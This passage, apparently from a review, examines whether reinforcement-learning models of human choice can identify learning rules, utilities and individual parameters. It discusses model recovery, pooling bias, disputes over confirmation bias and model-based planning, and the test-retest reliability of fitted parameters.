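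Halving the error for a machine generally requires four times as many plays on it. Good learners soon stop playing bad machines, and the number of plays on a bad machine may grow only with the logarithm of total plays. Quadrupling the plays on it could then require extending the record from 100 total plays to 100 million.

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) tried to recover what the learner believes about the machines rather than what the machines actually pay. The learner's beliefs are often more relevant in studies of people, because the experimenter already knows the payouts. In their setup, the observer doesn't see the payouts but can estimate the learner's choice probabilities on each play. For a family of learners that choose partly at random according to how uncertain they are, Petriconi and colleagues show how to convert these probabilities into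 differences between the learner's estimates.

Converting choice probabilities into differences in value becomes unreliable as the choices settle. With softmax and β = 2, for example, the difference in value is half the log-odds. Measuring a probability of 0.50 as 0.51 changes the estimated difference by only 0.02, but measuring 0.98 as 0.99 changes it by 0.35. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the plays on which the learner is still exploring.

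### Learning what money is worth and how people learn

Economists who study how people learn to play games usually assume that a payoff of $5 is worth 5 to the player. Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, tried to estimate what money is worth to people at the same time as how they learn. Each option has an attraction A, which plays the same role as Q. After each round, the attraction becomes

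A(new) = [φA + f × u(m)]/N

where u(m) is the worth, or utility, of m dollars. The weight φ controls how much of the old attraction survives, and can be different for the option the player chose (φ₁) and for the others (φ₀). The weight f on the latest payoff is 1 for the chosen option. Players can often work out what another option would have paid, so f is δ₀ for an unchosen option that would have paid less and δ₁ for one that would have paid at least as much. N sets the scale of the update and can change over time. Softmax then turns the attractions into choices.

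This model includes many others as special cases. For example, it becomes the delta rule when N = 1/α, φ₁ = N − 1, φ₀ = N and both δs are 0.

Xie first considered adding a constant to the utility of every payoff while leaving the starting attractions unchanged. The choices stay the same only if the player treats chosen and unchosen options alike, with φ₁ = φ₀ and δ₀ = δ₁ = 1. If both δs are 0.5, a constant of 2 adds 2 to the chosen option but only 1 to the others, so the player becomes more likely to repeat choices. Assuming that $0 has a utility of 0 therefore means assuming that players treat $0 as the line between success and failure.

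The central claim is that choices can identify the utilities and the learning weights together. The proof compares two histories that are identical until one round, when the player chooses option j in one and option k in the other. It then adds the log-odds of j over k in the next round of both histories. This total, multiplied by N, equals (φ₀ + φ₁) times the log-odds before the round in which the histories differ, plus a term that depends only on payoffs. Changing the earlier history changes the log-odds but not the payoff term, so the resulting change in the total gives (φ₀ + φ₁)/N. Further comparisons across rounds give N.

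To find the utilities, the researcher can use cases where the same outcome occurs in the first two rounds. The log-odds after each round give an equation with the same two unknowns, the utility of the chosen payoff and the weighted utility of the other payoff. If φ₁ and φ₀ differ, the two equations have a unique solution. If they are equal, the researcher needs games with suitably varied payoffs, and if both δs are also 1, only differences in utility can be identified from choices.

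Xie makes several assumptions to get this result:

- Everyone has the same utility function and learning rule, and prefers more money to less.
- The game lasts at least three rounds.
- The number of players is unlimited, so that the researcher knows the choice probabilities after every history.
- β and the first value of N are set to 1, because no data could separate them from the scale of the other quantities.

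Even with these assumptions, the claim is too general. Xie applies it to models that include the delta rule, but the keen and reluctant players are a counterexample, because we can raise every payoff and every starting attraction by the same amount without changing any choice. The proof goes wrong when it subtracts the two log-odds to separate φ₁ from φ₀. The result is the sum of the two attractions, but the proof treats it as their difference. A constant shift changes the sum but not the difference, which is all we can infer from choices.

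The exception is narrow. When N = 1 and the other weights stay constant, a shift is undetectable for a player with φ₁ ≠ φ₀ only if 1 − φ₀ = δ(1 − φ₁) for both δs. The delta rule meets this condition because an unchosen option keeps all of its value and the latest payoff doesn't affect it. A rule that makes the values of unchosen options fade toward zero usually fails to meet it.

### A simulation and 463 players

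Xie tested the method on simulated players in a coordination game. A safe option always paid $4, while a risky option paid $9 if the other player also took it and $1 otherwise. The simulated players valued m dollars at √m. Xie generated 100 datasets, each with 500 pairs playing 50 rounds, and estimated the learning weights under different assumptions about utility.

| Assumed utility of m dollars | Estimate of δ₀ (true value 0.5) | Estimate of δ₁ (true value 0.8) |
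|---|---|---|
| √m (correct) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| m | 1.76 | 0.52 |
| √m + 2 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Estimated from the choices | 0.51 | 0.79 |

A researcher who treated money as utility would conclude that players pay more attention to payoffs they were lucky to miss than to ones they should regret missing, when the opposite is true. Even if the researcher got the players' attitude to risk right, using the wrong zero point would still produce a large error in δ₀. Estimating utility from the choices removes nearly all the bias, but makes the estimates of δ₀ vary more than twice as much from one simulated dataset to the next. The method therefore needs a lot of data, and Xie notes that Salmon's more pessimistic simulations in 2001 used only 40 players.

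Xie then reanalyzed an experiment by Selten and Chmura in which 864 students played one of 12 two-option games for 200 rounds. Many students didn't seem to respond to what their opponents had done. Xie excluded these students and pooled the remaining 463, assuming that they all had the same utility function and learned in the same way.

The data clearly rejected the idea that money equals utility. Each extra point was worth less than the one before, and a payoff of zero had negative utility, so players seem to have treated it as a failure. Xie finds this plausible because they had come expecting to earn something. The full model also did better than the simpler models at predicting choices in games it hadn't been fitted to.

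About 92 percent of a chosen option's attraction carried over to the next round, compared with 25 percent for an unchosen one. The estimates of δ₀ and δ₁, 2.6 and 3.2, give missed payoffs more weight than received ones in a single round, but received payoffs add up to more over time because their effect fades more slowly. A steady payoff with a utility of 1 would eventually give an option an attraction of about 12 if the player always chose it and 3.4 to 4.2 if the player never did. Xie concludes that people judge the option they chose mainly on its past record and the other option mainly on the latest round. These estimates are far from the condition under which a constant shift is undetectable, since 1 − φ₀ is about 0.76 and δ(1 − φ₁) is at most 0.26.

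These results describe a pooled group and may not describe any one student. Xie explains that we couldn't identify the most general version of the model even from an endless record of one person, because the weights could change every round, so there would always be more unknowns than observations. We could identify a version with a few fixed parameters from an endless record if the influence of early choices fades. But if it fades, we can't recover the starting attractions, which we need to locate zero for a delta-rule learner.

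### Inferring hidden incentives

An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, address a related problem in which several learners respond to a payoff rule that the observer can't see, such as an online platform's secret system of bonuses. Their learners know what every option would have paid, given what the others did, and update all of them:

Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αu(a, others' actions)

The learners then choose by softmax, with some extra random exploration. The method starts with a guess at the payoff rule, calculates what each learner would have done under it, and adjusts the guess to make the observed actions more likely.

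This learner treats chosen and unchosen options alike, so adding a constant to all its payoffs doesn't change its choices. An and Du prove that choices therefore identify only the differences between a player's payoffs, given what the others did. If β is also unknown, choices identify those differences only up to scale. The proof covers a simplified player who responds directly to the others' actions and doesn't learn gradually.

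In simulations with 3 to 300 learners, the method recovered payoff differences well when it assumed the correct learning parameters. When it assumed incorrect ones, such as the wrong β, it was much worse at predicting how learners with new parameters would behave under the same payoff rule.

### What we still have to assume

If we know the form of the update rule, we can often infer the learning rate and the payoffs together. But assuming a different rule can change the answer. Suppose a player who has tried the left machine once will choose it again with probability 0.73, and we assume α = 0.5, β = 2 and starting values of 0. Under the delta rule, the left machine is worth 1, and we know nothing about the right. Under the rule in An and Du's model, the left machine is worth 1 more than the right. If the player is the keen player from earlier, the right machine is actually worth more. Observing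 more choices could expose the mistake, but only if we also consider the delta rule.

We also have to assume that learners move toward what they find rewarding, since Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to learning as well as to settled choices.

An observer can rely less on a particular rule by changing the incentives. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) analyze an observer who varies the bonus for each action every round. If a fully informed person switches from coffee to tea when the bonus for tea reaches $3, they value coffee $3 more than tea. Someone who is still learning will sometimes choose wrongly, but Dogan and colleagues prove that the observer can still estimate these differences if the mistakes become rare quickly enough. The differences can be measured in dollars, assuming people simply add the bonuses to their other rewards. The observer still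 can't determine the total value of each drink, because adding the same amount to all of them wouldn't change any choice.

We can't locate zero for a delta-rule learner without knowing either what the person expected at the start or how much they value some other option, such as walking away. Even in a newly invented game, players may arrive with expectations about how much they will earn. For most things an adult wants, the relevant expectations formed years before anyone began keeping a record.

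## Can the right learning rule be picked out from realistic data?

With realistic data, we can often rule out poor candidate rules, but we often can't choose between the best ones. We can also learn more about which rule fits a group of people than about which rule a particular person follows.

### Choosing between rules

To compare learning rules, a researcher fits each one to the same choices and calculates how probable those choices are under its best-fitting parameters. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood and usually work with its logarithm. A rule with more parameters can fit chance patterns in the data more closely, so most comparisons penalize extra parameters. Under the Akaike information criterion, an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth including. The threshold under the Bayesian information criterion is half the logarithm of the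 number of choices, or about 2.6 for 200 choices. Researchers can instead fit each rule to some of the choices and test how well it predicts the rest.

Model comparison methods nearly always produce a winner, even when the data can barely separate the candidates. Researchers use model recovery to check whether to trust that winner. They simulate many datasets from each candidate rule, run the comparison on each dataset, and count how often each rule wins. A confusion matrix shows the results, with a row for each rule that generated data and a column for each rule that the comparison selected.

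The original player and the forgetful learner from the first section are a simple example. They first differ on the fourth play, when they choose left with probabilities 0.38 and 0.32. If we see only that choice and select the learner more likely to make it, we will select the original player after a left choice and the forgetful learner after a right one. The table also shows what happens if we see 100 independent choices from learners of the same type with the same history.

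| True learner | One choice: select original | One choice: select forgetful | 100 choices: select original | 100 choices: select forgetful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original player | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Forgetful learner | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With one choice, the comparison selects the forgetful learner 68 percent of the time when that learner is the true one, and 62 percent of the time when the original player is. If both were equally likely beforehand, a result of "forgetful" is right only 52 percent of the time. We therefore have to read down the columns as well as along the rows. With 100 choices, a result of "forgetful" is right 74 percent of the time, and it takes about 1,000 choices to get both learners right 97 percent of the time.

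Real comparisons are harder because the researcher also has to estimate α and β. But a long session contains many different histories, and some of them separate the rules better than this one. The matrix also depends on the parameter values used in the simulations. If β is close to 0, for example, no comparison could separate the two learners. A matrix built from very consistent simulated players would therefore be of little use in a study of erratic people.

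### Learning from payoffs or predicting an opponent

Economists have tested model recovery most thoroughly on games between two or more players. Much of their debate concerned reinforcement learning and belief learning. Reinforcement learners learn which of their own options have paid well. Belief learners use their opponents' past moves to predict the next one, then favor the best response to it.

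Suppose a player wins 4 points for matching an opponent's choice of left or right, and nothing otherwise. The player picks left and the opponent picks right. A reinforcement learner gets no points, so it has no new reason to favor either side. A belief learner notices that right would have won 4 points and becomes more likely to pick it.

The experience-weighted attraction model, by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, resembles Xie's model but has a single weight, δ, for all missed payoffs. If δ is 0, the model is a form of reinforcement learning. If δ is 1 and certain other parameters take suitable values, it is equivalent to belief learning. Estimating δ therefore seems like a good way to tell which kind of learner someone is.

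In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) tested four such statistical approaches on simulated players whose learning rules were known. All four had difficulty identifying the rule that had produced the data. In a follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon concluded that the usual tests have little power to reject incorrect models. A good fit in an actual experiment is therefore weak evidence for a rule, because the wrong rule would probably have fit well too.

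The follow-up collected other kinds of data from real players, which suggested that people change their decision rule during a game. If so, any comparison between fixed rules is misspecified.

These results affected how seriously theorists took the experiments. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) left much of this literature out of their review, citing first lack of space and then Salmon's finding.

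### Why the rules look alike

Identifying the learning rule is difficult partly because of the games used in experiments. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, studied the matching game above, where both players choose each side half the time in equilibrium. A player with β = 0 also does this, so δ can't be identified.

The problem is nearly as bad for players close to equilibrium. Suppose a player starts with no preference and adds the full value of each payoff to an option's attraction. After the round described above, a player with δ = 1 and β = 0.2 picks right with probability 0.69, while one with δ = 0 stays at 0.50. With β = 0.02, the first player's probability is only 0.52. Ichimura and Bracht conclude that this game is poorly suited to comparing the two kinds of learning if people play close to equilibrium, though it may work when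 they don't.

Easy games cause a similar problem. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, point out that players will soon find the best option and stick to it if the game is simple or the players are sharp. Their choices then hardly change, so there is little learning to study.

James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the causes of Salmon's result in two bidding tasks. One was an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In the other, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a bidder states a price and a random draw determines what they would pay. James and Reagle simulated bidders over 50 rounds, gave them the same random draws, and compared their probabilities of making each bid. Their test counted two bidders as different only if, for some amount, their chances of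 bidding that amount or less differed by about 0.1 or more.

In the second task, a reinforcement learner and a belief learner, both with perfect memory, were indistinguishable at five of the six tested values of a third parameter, κ, which controls whether attractions accumulate or average out. The auction separated learners somewhat better, but even there, large differences in the parameters often had no detectable effect.

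James and Reagle then reversed the experiment, keeping the parameters the same and changing the random draws 999 times. In the second task, under most settings, the test usually classified these identical learners as different, because luck in the early rounds had shaped their behavior more than their learning parameters. Two people who behave very differently by the end of a session may therefore have learned in the same way. Estimation is still possible, since a researcher can see the draws and take them into account.

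The estimate of δ also depends on the assumed zero point of utility, as Xie found.

### Do larger samples help?

Camerer, Ho and Chong are more optimistic. They argue that if people followed simple reinforcement or belief learning, estimates from the combined model would usually show it in many games with reasonable sample sizes. They also penalize the combined model for its extra parameters, so it shouldn't be favored just because it is more flexible. They cite Salmon, and Cabrales and García-Fontes, in support.

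The second of these studies supports them only if "reasonable" means much longer than a normal experiment. Cabrales and García-Fontes simulated 14 players with different parameters and tried to recover three parameters for each player, including δ, which runs from 0 for reinforcement learning to 1 for belief learning. They did this 200 times for each game and length. In a coordination game with 30 rounds, the typical error in δ under maximum likelihood was between 0.18 and 0.45, depending on the player, which is very large for that range. The fitting procedure also failed to find an answer in a third to two-thirds of the simulations for each player.

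Estimates from 50 or 100 rounds were not much better than those from 30, and they only began to look reasonable at around 500. With 1,000 rounds, the typical error fell below 0.02. Experiments of this kind usually last 30 to 50 rounds. Few people would play the same game 500 times with steady attention, and Salmon's follow-up suggests that their learning rule might change as they played.

Some quantities remain hard to estimate even with many rounds of data. Ichimura and Bracht simulated one pair of reinforcement learners and tried to recover their initial preference for one side. In one case the true preference was 0, but after 500 rounds the estimates still averaged −7.9, with a standard deviation of 76. The median was almost exactly 0, so a minority of extreme estimates caused the bias. Later rounds add almost no information about the initial preference because its effect on behavior fades.

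A longer record can even mislead researchers if players never forget. In a coordination game, such players eventually settle on one of the stable outcomes, and chance helps determine which one. Cabrales and García-Fontes explain that a careless player who settles on the outcome they initially favored can look like a very consistent player, and further rounds would only add more of the same choices.

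Both studies recommend observing more people. In 16 of 24 comparisons, Ichimura and Bracht got more precise estimates from five pairs playing 40 rounds each than from one pair playing 200 rounds. They advise experimenters to recruit more players for shorter sessions. But their simulated players all had the same parameters, so each extra pair added data about the same learning process. Recruiting more people is good advice for learning about a population, but it doesn't add data about how one particular person learns.

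The best-fitting rule also depends on the game. Camerer and colleagues plotted estimates from 20 datasets and found that the estimates didn't cluster around any one simple rule. Estimates for many games with mixed equilibria, such as the matching game, were close to reinforcement learning, while those for other games were scattered widely. A person may therefore use different rules in different games, so identifying their rule in one game might not tell us how they learn in another.

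### When a crowd looks like a learner

Pooling data from people who differ can make one learning rule look like another. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that pooling tends to bias results toward reinforcement learning over belief learning, sometimes severely. The bias appears both when researchers compare how well the two rules fit and when they estimate each rule's weight in a combined model.

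As an extreme example, suppose nobody in a group learns. Half the people always choose left with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A researcher who doesn't know which half a new person belongs to expects them to choose left with probability 0.5. If that person chooses left once, they probably belong to the first half, so the researcher's estimate rises to 0.68. After a second left choice, it rises to 0.76.

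If some people prefer left from the start, their early choices of left will predict their later ones, which looks like reinforcement in a model that treats everyone as identical. The same thing can happen when everyone is a belief learner but some respond more strongly than others, because a person's past choices indicate how strongly that person responds. Reinforcement models use a person's own past choices to predict the next one, while belief models use the opponents' choices, so pooling people unfairly favors reinforcement models.

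Wilcox found that researchers can greatly reduce the bias by assuming that each person's parameters come from a distribution and estimating that distribution, even if they get its shape wrong. For short experiments, Cabrales and García-Fontes also found that they could estimate the distribution with little or no bias even when the estimates for individuals were poor, though they tried only one type of distribution. These methods make a correct conclusion about the group more likely, but they don't necessarily identify the rule that any one member follows.

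We could avoid Wilcox's problem by comparing the rules separately for each person. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* did this for 28 people who played a two-option game 60 times against the same opponent. A model based on the players' stated beliefs did better than reinforcement learning for 20 of the 28. The other eight may have learned differently, or the comparison may have been wrong for some of them, since 60 rounds is short compared with the simulations.

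### Good news or habit?

Psychologists have had a similar dispute over whether individuals learn more from good news than from bad. In several slot-machine studies, the best-fitting model had a higher learning rate when a payout was better than expected than when it was worse. In 2017, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues extended this to experiments that also showed players what the machine they hadn't chosen would have paid. Players learned more about that machine when its payout was worse than expected, so they seemed to learn most from whatever confirmed their choice.

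Kentaro Katahira argued in 2018 that a tendency to repeat choices could produce the same result. Suppose an optimist has β = 2 and a learning rate of 0.5 for good news but only 0.1 for bad news. A repeater has β = 1.2 and a learning rate of 0.5 for both. The repeater also has a habit strength for each machine, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to 1 each time the player picks that machine. The repeater adds 0.8 times the difference between the two strengths (left minus right) to the log-odds of choosing left. Both players start by valuing each machine at 0.

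| Outcomes so far, all on the left machine | Optimist's chance of choosing left | Repeater's chance of choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Win, failure | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Failure | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Failure, failure | 0.50 | 0.65 |

After a win and a failure, both players still favor the left machine. A researcher who considers only learning rates will conclude that the repeater ignored the failure, although the repeater learned from it just as fast as from the win. If the machine has never paid, the optimist has no reason to return to it, but the repeater becomes more likely to return with every play.

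In 2021, Michiyo Sugawara and Katahira fitted a model that included both unequal learning and a tendency to repeat choices. In simulations, they could use it to identify which process had produced the data. In their own online experiment, the tendency to repeat explained people's choices better than unequal learning did. They also reanalyzed two earlier datasets that had seemed to show unequal learning, and confirmed it in only one.

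Palminteri replied in 2023 with a reanalysis of nine experiments, including some from the critics, with 363 people and about 126,000 choices. When the models included a gradual tendency to repeat choices, the estimated bias toward confirming news shrank but remained in the data as a whole, and it was statistically significant in most of the experiments. Earlier studies therefore seem to have exaggerated the bias by leaving out habit, but habit doesn't seem to explain all of it, at least as these models represent it.

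Comparing how often people repeat unrewarded choices with how often they repeat rewarded ones helps to separate the explanations. The dispute is mostly about the average person. An average bias could arise because everyone is slightly biased, or because some people are strongly biased and others only have a habit. A particular person's record may contain too few informative sequences to show which group they belong to.

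### Planning ahead in two steps

A second dispute is about whether people repeat whatever was rewarded or work out how their actions lead to rewards. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced an influential test in 2011. In each round, a player first chooses between two options, which we can call spaceships. Spaceship A goes to the red planet 70 percent of the time and the blue planet 30 percent of the time, and spaceship B does the reverse. There, the player makes a second choice that may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

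Suppose spaceship A makes a rare trip to the blue planet and the player wins. A model-free learner credits the spaceship and becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner credits the blue planet and becomes more likely to choose B, which usually goes there. The 17 people in the original study seemed to use both kinds of learning. Reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the trip had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts.

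Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in 2020 that a purely model-based player with a mistaken idea of the task can produce the same mixture. One of their simulated players learned more from common trips than from rare ones. The table shows a simplified version in which each planet has a single value that starts at 0.5. The ordinary planner has a learning rate of 0.5, and the mistaken planner's rate is 0.8 after a common trip and 0.2 after a rare one. Both compare the spaceships by the average value of the planets they lead to, with β = 5. The model-free player has a learning rate of 0.5 and β = 2.

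| Chance of repeating the first choice | Common trip, win | Common trip, no win | Rare trip, win | Rare trip, no win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free player | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary planner | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Mistaken planner | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The mistaken planner repeats a rewarded choice with probability 0.57 and an unrewarded one with probability 0.43, averaged over the two kinds of trip. Researchers using a standard analysis would interpret this difference as a sign of model-free learning. A player who combined suitable amounts of model-free and model-based learning would have exactly the same four probabilities.

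Feher da Silva and Hare therefore gave two groups of just over 20 people much more detailed instructions, built into a story that gave a reason for every feature of the task. In one story, wind sometimes blew a magic carpet off course to the wrong mountain. The players made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare also found evidence that many people who receive the usual instructions misunderstand the task in important ways.

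People may still use model-free learning when they don't know how their actions lead to rewards, and plan when they do. In 2022, Pedro Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues gave people a related task without first explaining its structure. Most began by repeating rewarded actions, and only a minority became model-based through experience alone. Model-based choices increased sharply once the experimenters explained how the task worked.

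Changing the instructions was informative here because collecting more choices under the original ones would not have ruled out either explanation. The dispute also matters for individuals, since researchers often score each person on how model-based they are and relate that score to traits such as compulsivity. If Feher da Silva and Hare are right, a low score could mean that someone relies on habit or that they misunderstood the game. Two people with the same score might have quite different ideas about how the spaceships work.

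### Do people learn from rewards at all?

In 2025, Anne Collins raised a more basic doubt, questioning whether the delta rule describes human learning even when it fits the data well. The evidence came from a task in which people see a picture, press one of three keys and find out whether that key was correct. Each block has two to six pictures, and the correct key for each picture stays the same throughout the block.

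With two pictures, people can remember the right key for each after a few attempts. With six, they learn more slowly, because working memory holds only a few items and loses them quickly. Earlier models explained this by combining working memory with a slower process that follows the delta rule. Collins reanalyzed seven datasets with 594 people and found that a different slow process fitted better, one that strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, even when that key was wrong.

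A habit process that ignores rewards can still help someone learn, because it copies working memory, which does respond to rewards. Suppose working memory leads someone to press the correct key 60 percent of the time and each of the two wrong keys 20 percent of the time. The habit will then become three times as strong for the correct key as for either wrong one.

People's mistakes separated the two accounts. Under the delta rule, pressing a wrong key should make a person less likely to press it again for that picture. People avoided their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures, but tended to repeat them when there were many, as we would expect if each press strengthens the habit of pressing that key. Both accounts predict gradual improvement, so a researcher who looked only at how quickly people improved would have missed the difference.

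Collins limits the conclusion to this type of task, which seems right. The feedback was completely reliable, so a person who remembered one correct answer had nothing more to learn about that picture. With a slot machine that pays out 80 percent of the time, remembering the last result is much less useful, and people may need something closer to a running average. The finding still weakens the usual argument for the delta rule, because memory and habit would also produce learning curves that the rule fits well.

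Like the dispute about good news, this comparison is more informative about people in general than about any one person. A combination of memory and habit can fit a large sample best even if some people in it learn slowly from rewards. To find out whether a particular person learns this way, we would need enough of their mistakes in the larger blocks, but good learners make few mistakes.

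## How precisely can one individual's learning be measured?

One individual's learning usually can't be measured very precisely. Even if we knew that a person follows the delta rule and chooses by softmax, we would still have to estimate that person's α and β from a few hundred choices, and quite different pairs of values can produce similar choices. If we test the person again a few weeks later, we often get different estimates, and it is hard to tell whether the person has changed or the estimates were inaccurate.

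### Learning fast or choosing consistently

The original player, with α = 0.5 and β = 2, behaves much like a steady player with α = 0.2 and β = 5, who learns more slowly but chooses more consistently. If both start with values of 0, each chooses left with probability 0.73 after one win on the left. The slow learner in the first section did the same, because αβ is 1 for all three. After a second win, the log-odds of choosing left are 1.5 for the original player and 1.8 for the steady player, which give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.86. We would need about 500 independent repetitions of the choice after two wins to expect evidence of 20 to 1, and about 900 to pick the right player 95 percent of the time.

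Unlike the exact trade between the worth of a payout and β, this one is only approximate, and some histories break it.

| Outcomes so far, all on the left machine | Original player's chance of choosing left | Steady player's chance of choosing left | Repetitions needed to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.73 | 0.73 | No number is enough |
| Win, win | 0.82 | 0.86 | 480–510 |
| Win, failure | 0.62 | 0.69 | 290–300 |
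| Ten wins | 0.88 | 0.99 | 17–34 |
| Ten wins, then three failures | 0.56 | 0.91 | 7–10 |

After ten wins, both players value the left machine at close to 1, so the difference between their choices mostly reflects β. The three failures then reveal α, because the original player's value for the machine falls by seven-eighths and the steady player's by only about half. Researchers can produce histories like this with a reversal task, in which the better option becomes the worse one without warning.

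The trade-off can be severe when outcomes are perfectly predictable. If someone learns slowly, each early win adds about αβ to the log-odds, so the choices provide little information about α or β separately. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports that the two couldn't be estimated independently. It fixed α at 0.06 for every participant and repeated the analysis with values from 0.01 to 0.20. Fixing α is sensible when studying something else, but it doesn't measure how fast each person learns.

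### Recovering known values

Parameter recovery shows how serious the problem is for a given task. Researchers usually report the correlation between the simulated players' true parameters and the fitted ones. A high correlation can hide a bias, since it would stay the same if every estimate were too high by 0.1.

In simulations by Ostwald and colleagues, the fitted learning rates were about right for true rates between 0.1 and 0.3, as long as choices weren't too noisy. Above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true rate and depended mainly on how noisy the choices were. A researcher could therefore mistake a difference in noise between two people for a difference in how fast they learn. The estimates of noise were much less biased.

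More choices help, but often more than one person can provide in a sitting. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* reports recovery for the spaceship task, including the weight that each player gives to planning over simply repeating rewarded choices. The correlation between true and recovered weights was 0.61 with 200 trials, 0.82 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 5,000. For the learning rate at the first stage, it was 0.54, 0.68 and 0.92. (Using response times as well as choices raised the figure for the planning weight at 200 trials to 0.90.)

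### Testing people twice

Recovery only involves simulated people, who follow the model exactly and never change. To find out how well the estimates work for real people, researchers test the same participants twice and see whether the results agree. They usually measure this test-retest reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

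An ICC of 1 means all the variation comes from lasting differences between people, and 0 means none of it does. Suppose learning rates in a group have a variance of 0.01, so that people typically differ from the average by 0.1, and errors in the estimates also have a variance of 0.01. If each person's learning rate stays the same between sessions, the ICC is 0.5. One person's estimate then has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction, which is wide for a number that must lie between 0 and 1. If we pick two people at random and test them twice, both tests will rank them in the same order about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. With an ICC of 0.9, this rises to 86 percent.

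The ICC also depends on how much the participants differ. In a more uniform group, with a learning-rate variance of 0.0025, the same errors would give an ICC of 0.2, even though we measured each person just as accurately. Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, excluded two participants who had chosen at chance level, partly because their unusual scores might have inflated the coefficients.

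Verbal labels for the ICC can be confusing too. Under one common convention, 0.6 is "good", and under another it is "moderate".

The first three studies in the table used reward learning tasks. The fourth modeled how wins and failures changed people's reported mood, using a forgetting factor that controls how long each event affects mood. The figures are ICCs for the first two studies and ordinary correlations between sessions for the fourth.

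| Study | People and interval | Task | Learning rate or forgetting factor | Choice consistency or sensitivity to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | 47 people, two weeks | Four slot machines, 200 choices | 0.60 for rewards, 0.63 for punishments | 0.52 for rewards, 0.45 for punishments |
| Schaaf and colleagues | 69 people, five weeks | Two options, 160 choices | 0.22 for gains, 0.22 for losses | 0.42 |
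| Schaaf and colleagues | 47 people, five weeks | Reversal task, 250 choices | About 0 for gains, 0.56 for losses | 0.61 |
| Waltmann and colleagues | 38 people, one week | Reversal task, 160 choices | Very poor to excellent, depending on the fitting method | Very poor to excellent, depending on the fitting method |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 54 to 138 people per task, two weeks | Lottery, quiz and puzzles, with mood ratings | 0.22 in the quiz, 0.21 in the puzzles, not significant in the lottery | 0.49 to 0.62 |

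The second study is *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023). Its results in the table come from the simpler of its two best-fitting models. The same participants also filled in a short personality questionnaire, which had reliabilities between 0.67 and 0.93. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that the usual tasks and models can't yet support claims about individuals, though they may still detect differences between groups.

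*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) found that the weight people gave to wins and failures was fairly stable between sessions, as was their baseline mood in two of the three tasks. Estimates of the forgetting factor varied more within a person than between people. So did estimates of how much a good mood made later outcomes seem better, which was also the hardest parameter to recover in simulations. In the puzzle task, the researchers secretly controlled the sequence of wins and failures. Giving people a different sequence in the second session didn't significantly reduce the correlations between sessions, so luck in the order of outcomes probably wasn't the main reason some estimates were unstable.

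People's preferences seem easier to measure than their learning. Mkrtchian and colleagues also gave their participants a gambling task without feedback, so there was nothing to learn. The reliabilities for risk aversion, loss aversion and choice consistency in that task were between 0.68 and 0.80. They may be this high because the researchers tailored the gambles to each person, offering choices that the person found difficult.

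### Borrowing information from the group

The fitting method matters so much in the study by Waltmann and colleagues because some methods use information about other people. The simplest method finds the parameters that make each person's own choices most probable. Hierarchical fitting also estimates how the parameters are distributed across the group, as in Wilcox's remedy for the bias from pooling, and pulls each person's estimate toward the group average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In a simple version, the result is

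estimate = w × (person's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose the average learning rate in a group is 0.3 and the variance between people is 0.01. One person's choices suggest a rate of 0.7, but that estimate has an error variance of 0.04. The weight on the person's own estimate, w, is then 0.2, and the hierarchical estimate is 0.38. This makes sense because rates near 0.7 are very rare in this group, so the high estimate is probably due largely to chance. Across the whole group, shrinkage would reduce the typical error from 0.20 to 0.09.

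Waltmann and colleagues found that shrinkage removes error more than it removes real differences between people. They simulated players from their participants' fitted parameters and estimated the reliability of the learning rate, which was 0.19 when they fitted each person separately and 0.71 when they used hierarchical fitting on both sessions together. Hierarchical fitting is therefore better for comparing people within a group.

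The method is less suitable for finding out what is unusual about one person. If the person in the example really does have a learning rate of 0.7, the method will give an estimate near 0.38 on average, and the error will be largest for the most unusual people. To raise w from 0.2 to 0.8, we would need to cut the error variance from 0.04 to 0.0025, which generally requires 16 times as much data. Waltmann and colleagues also point out that when someone is tested alone, there is no group data to draw on. They suggest using a reference sample, as the makers of psychological tests do. This would help with typical people, but it would pull everyone's estimate toward the reference sample.

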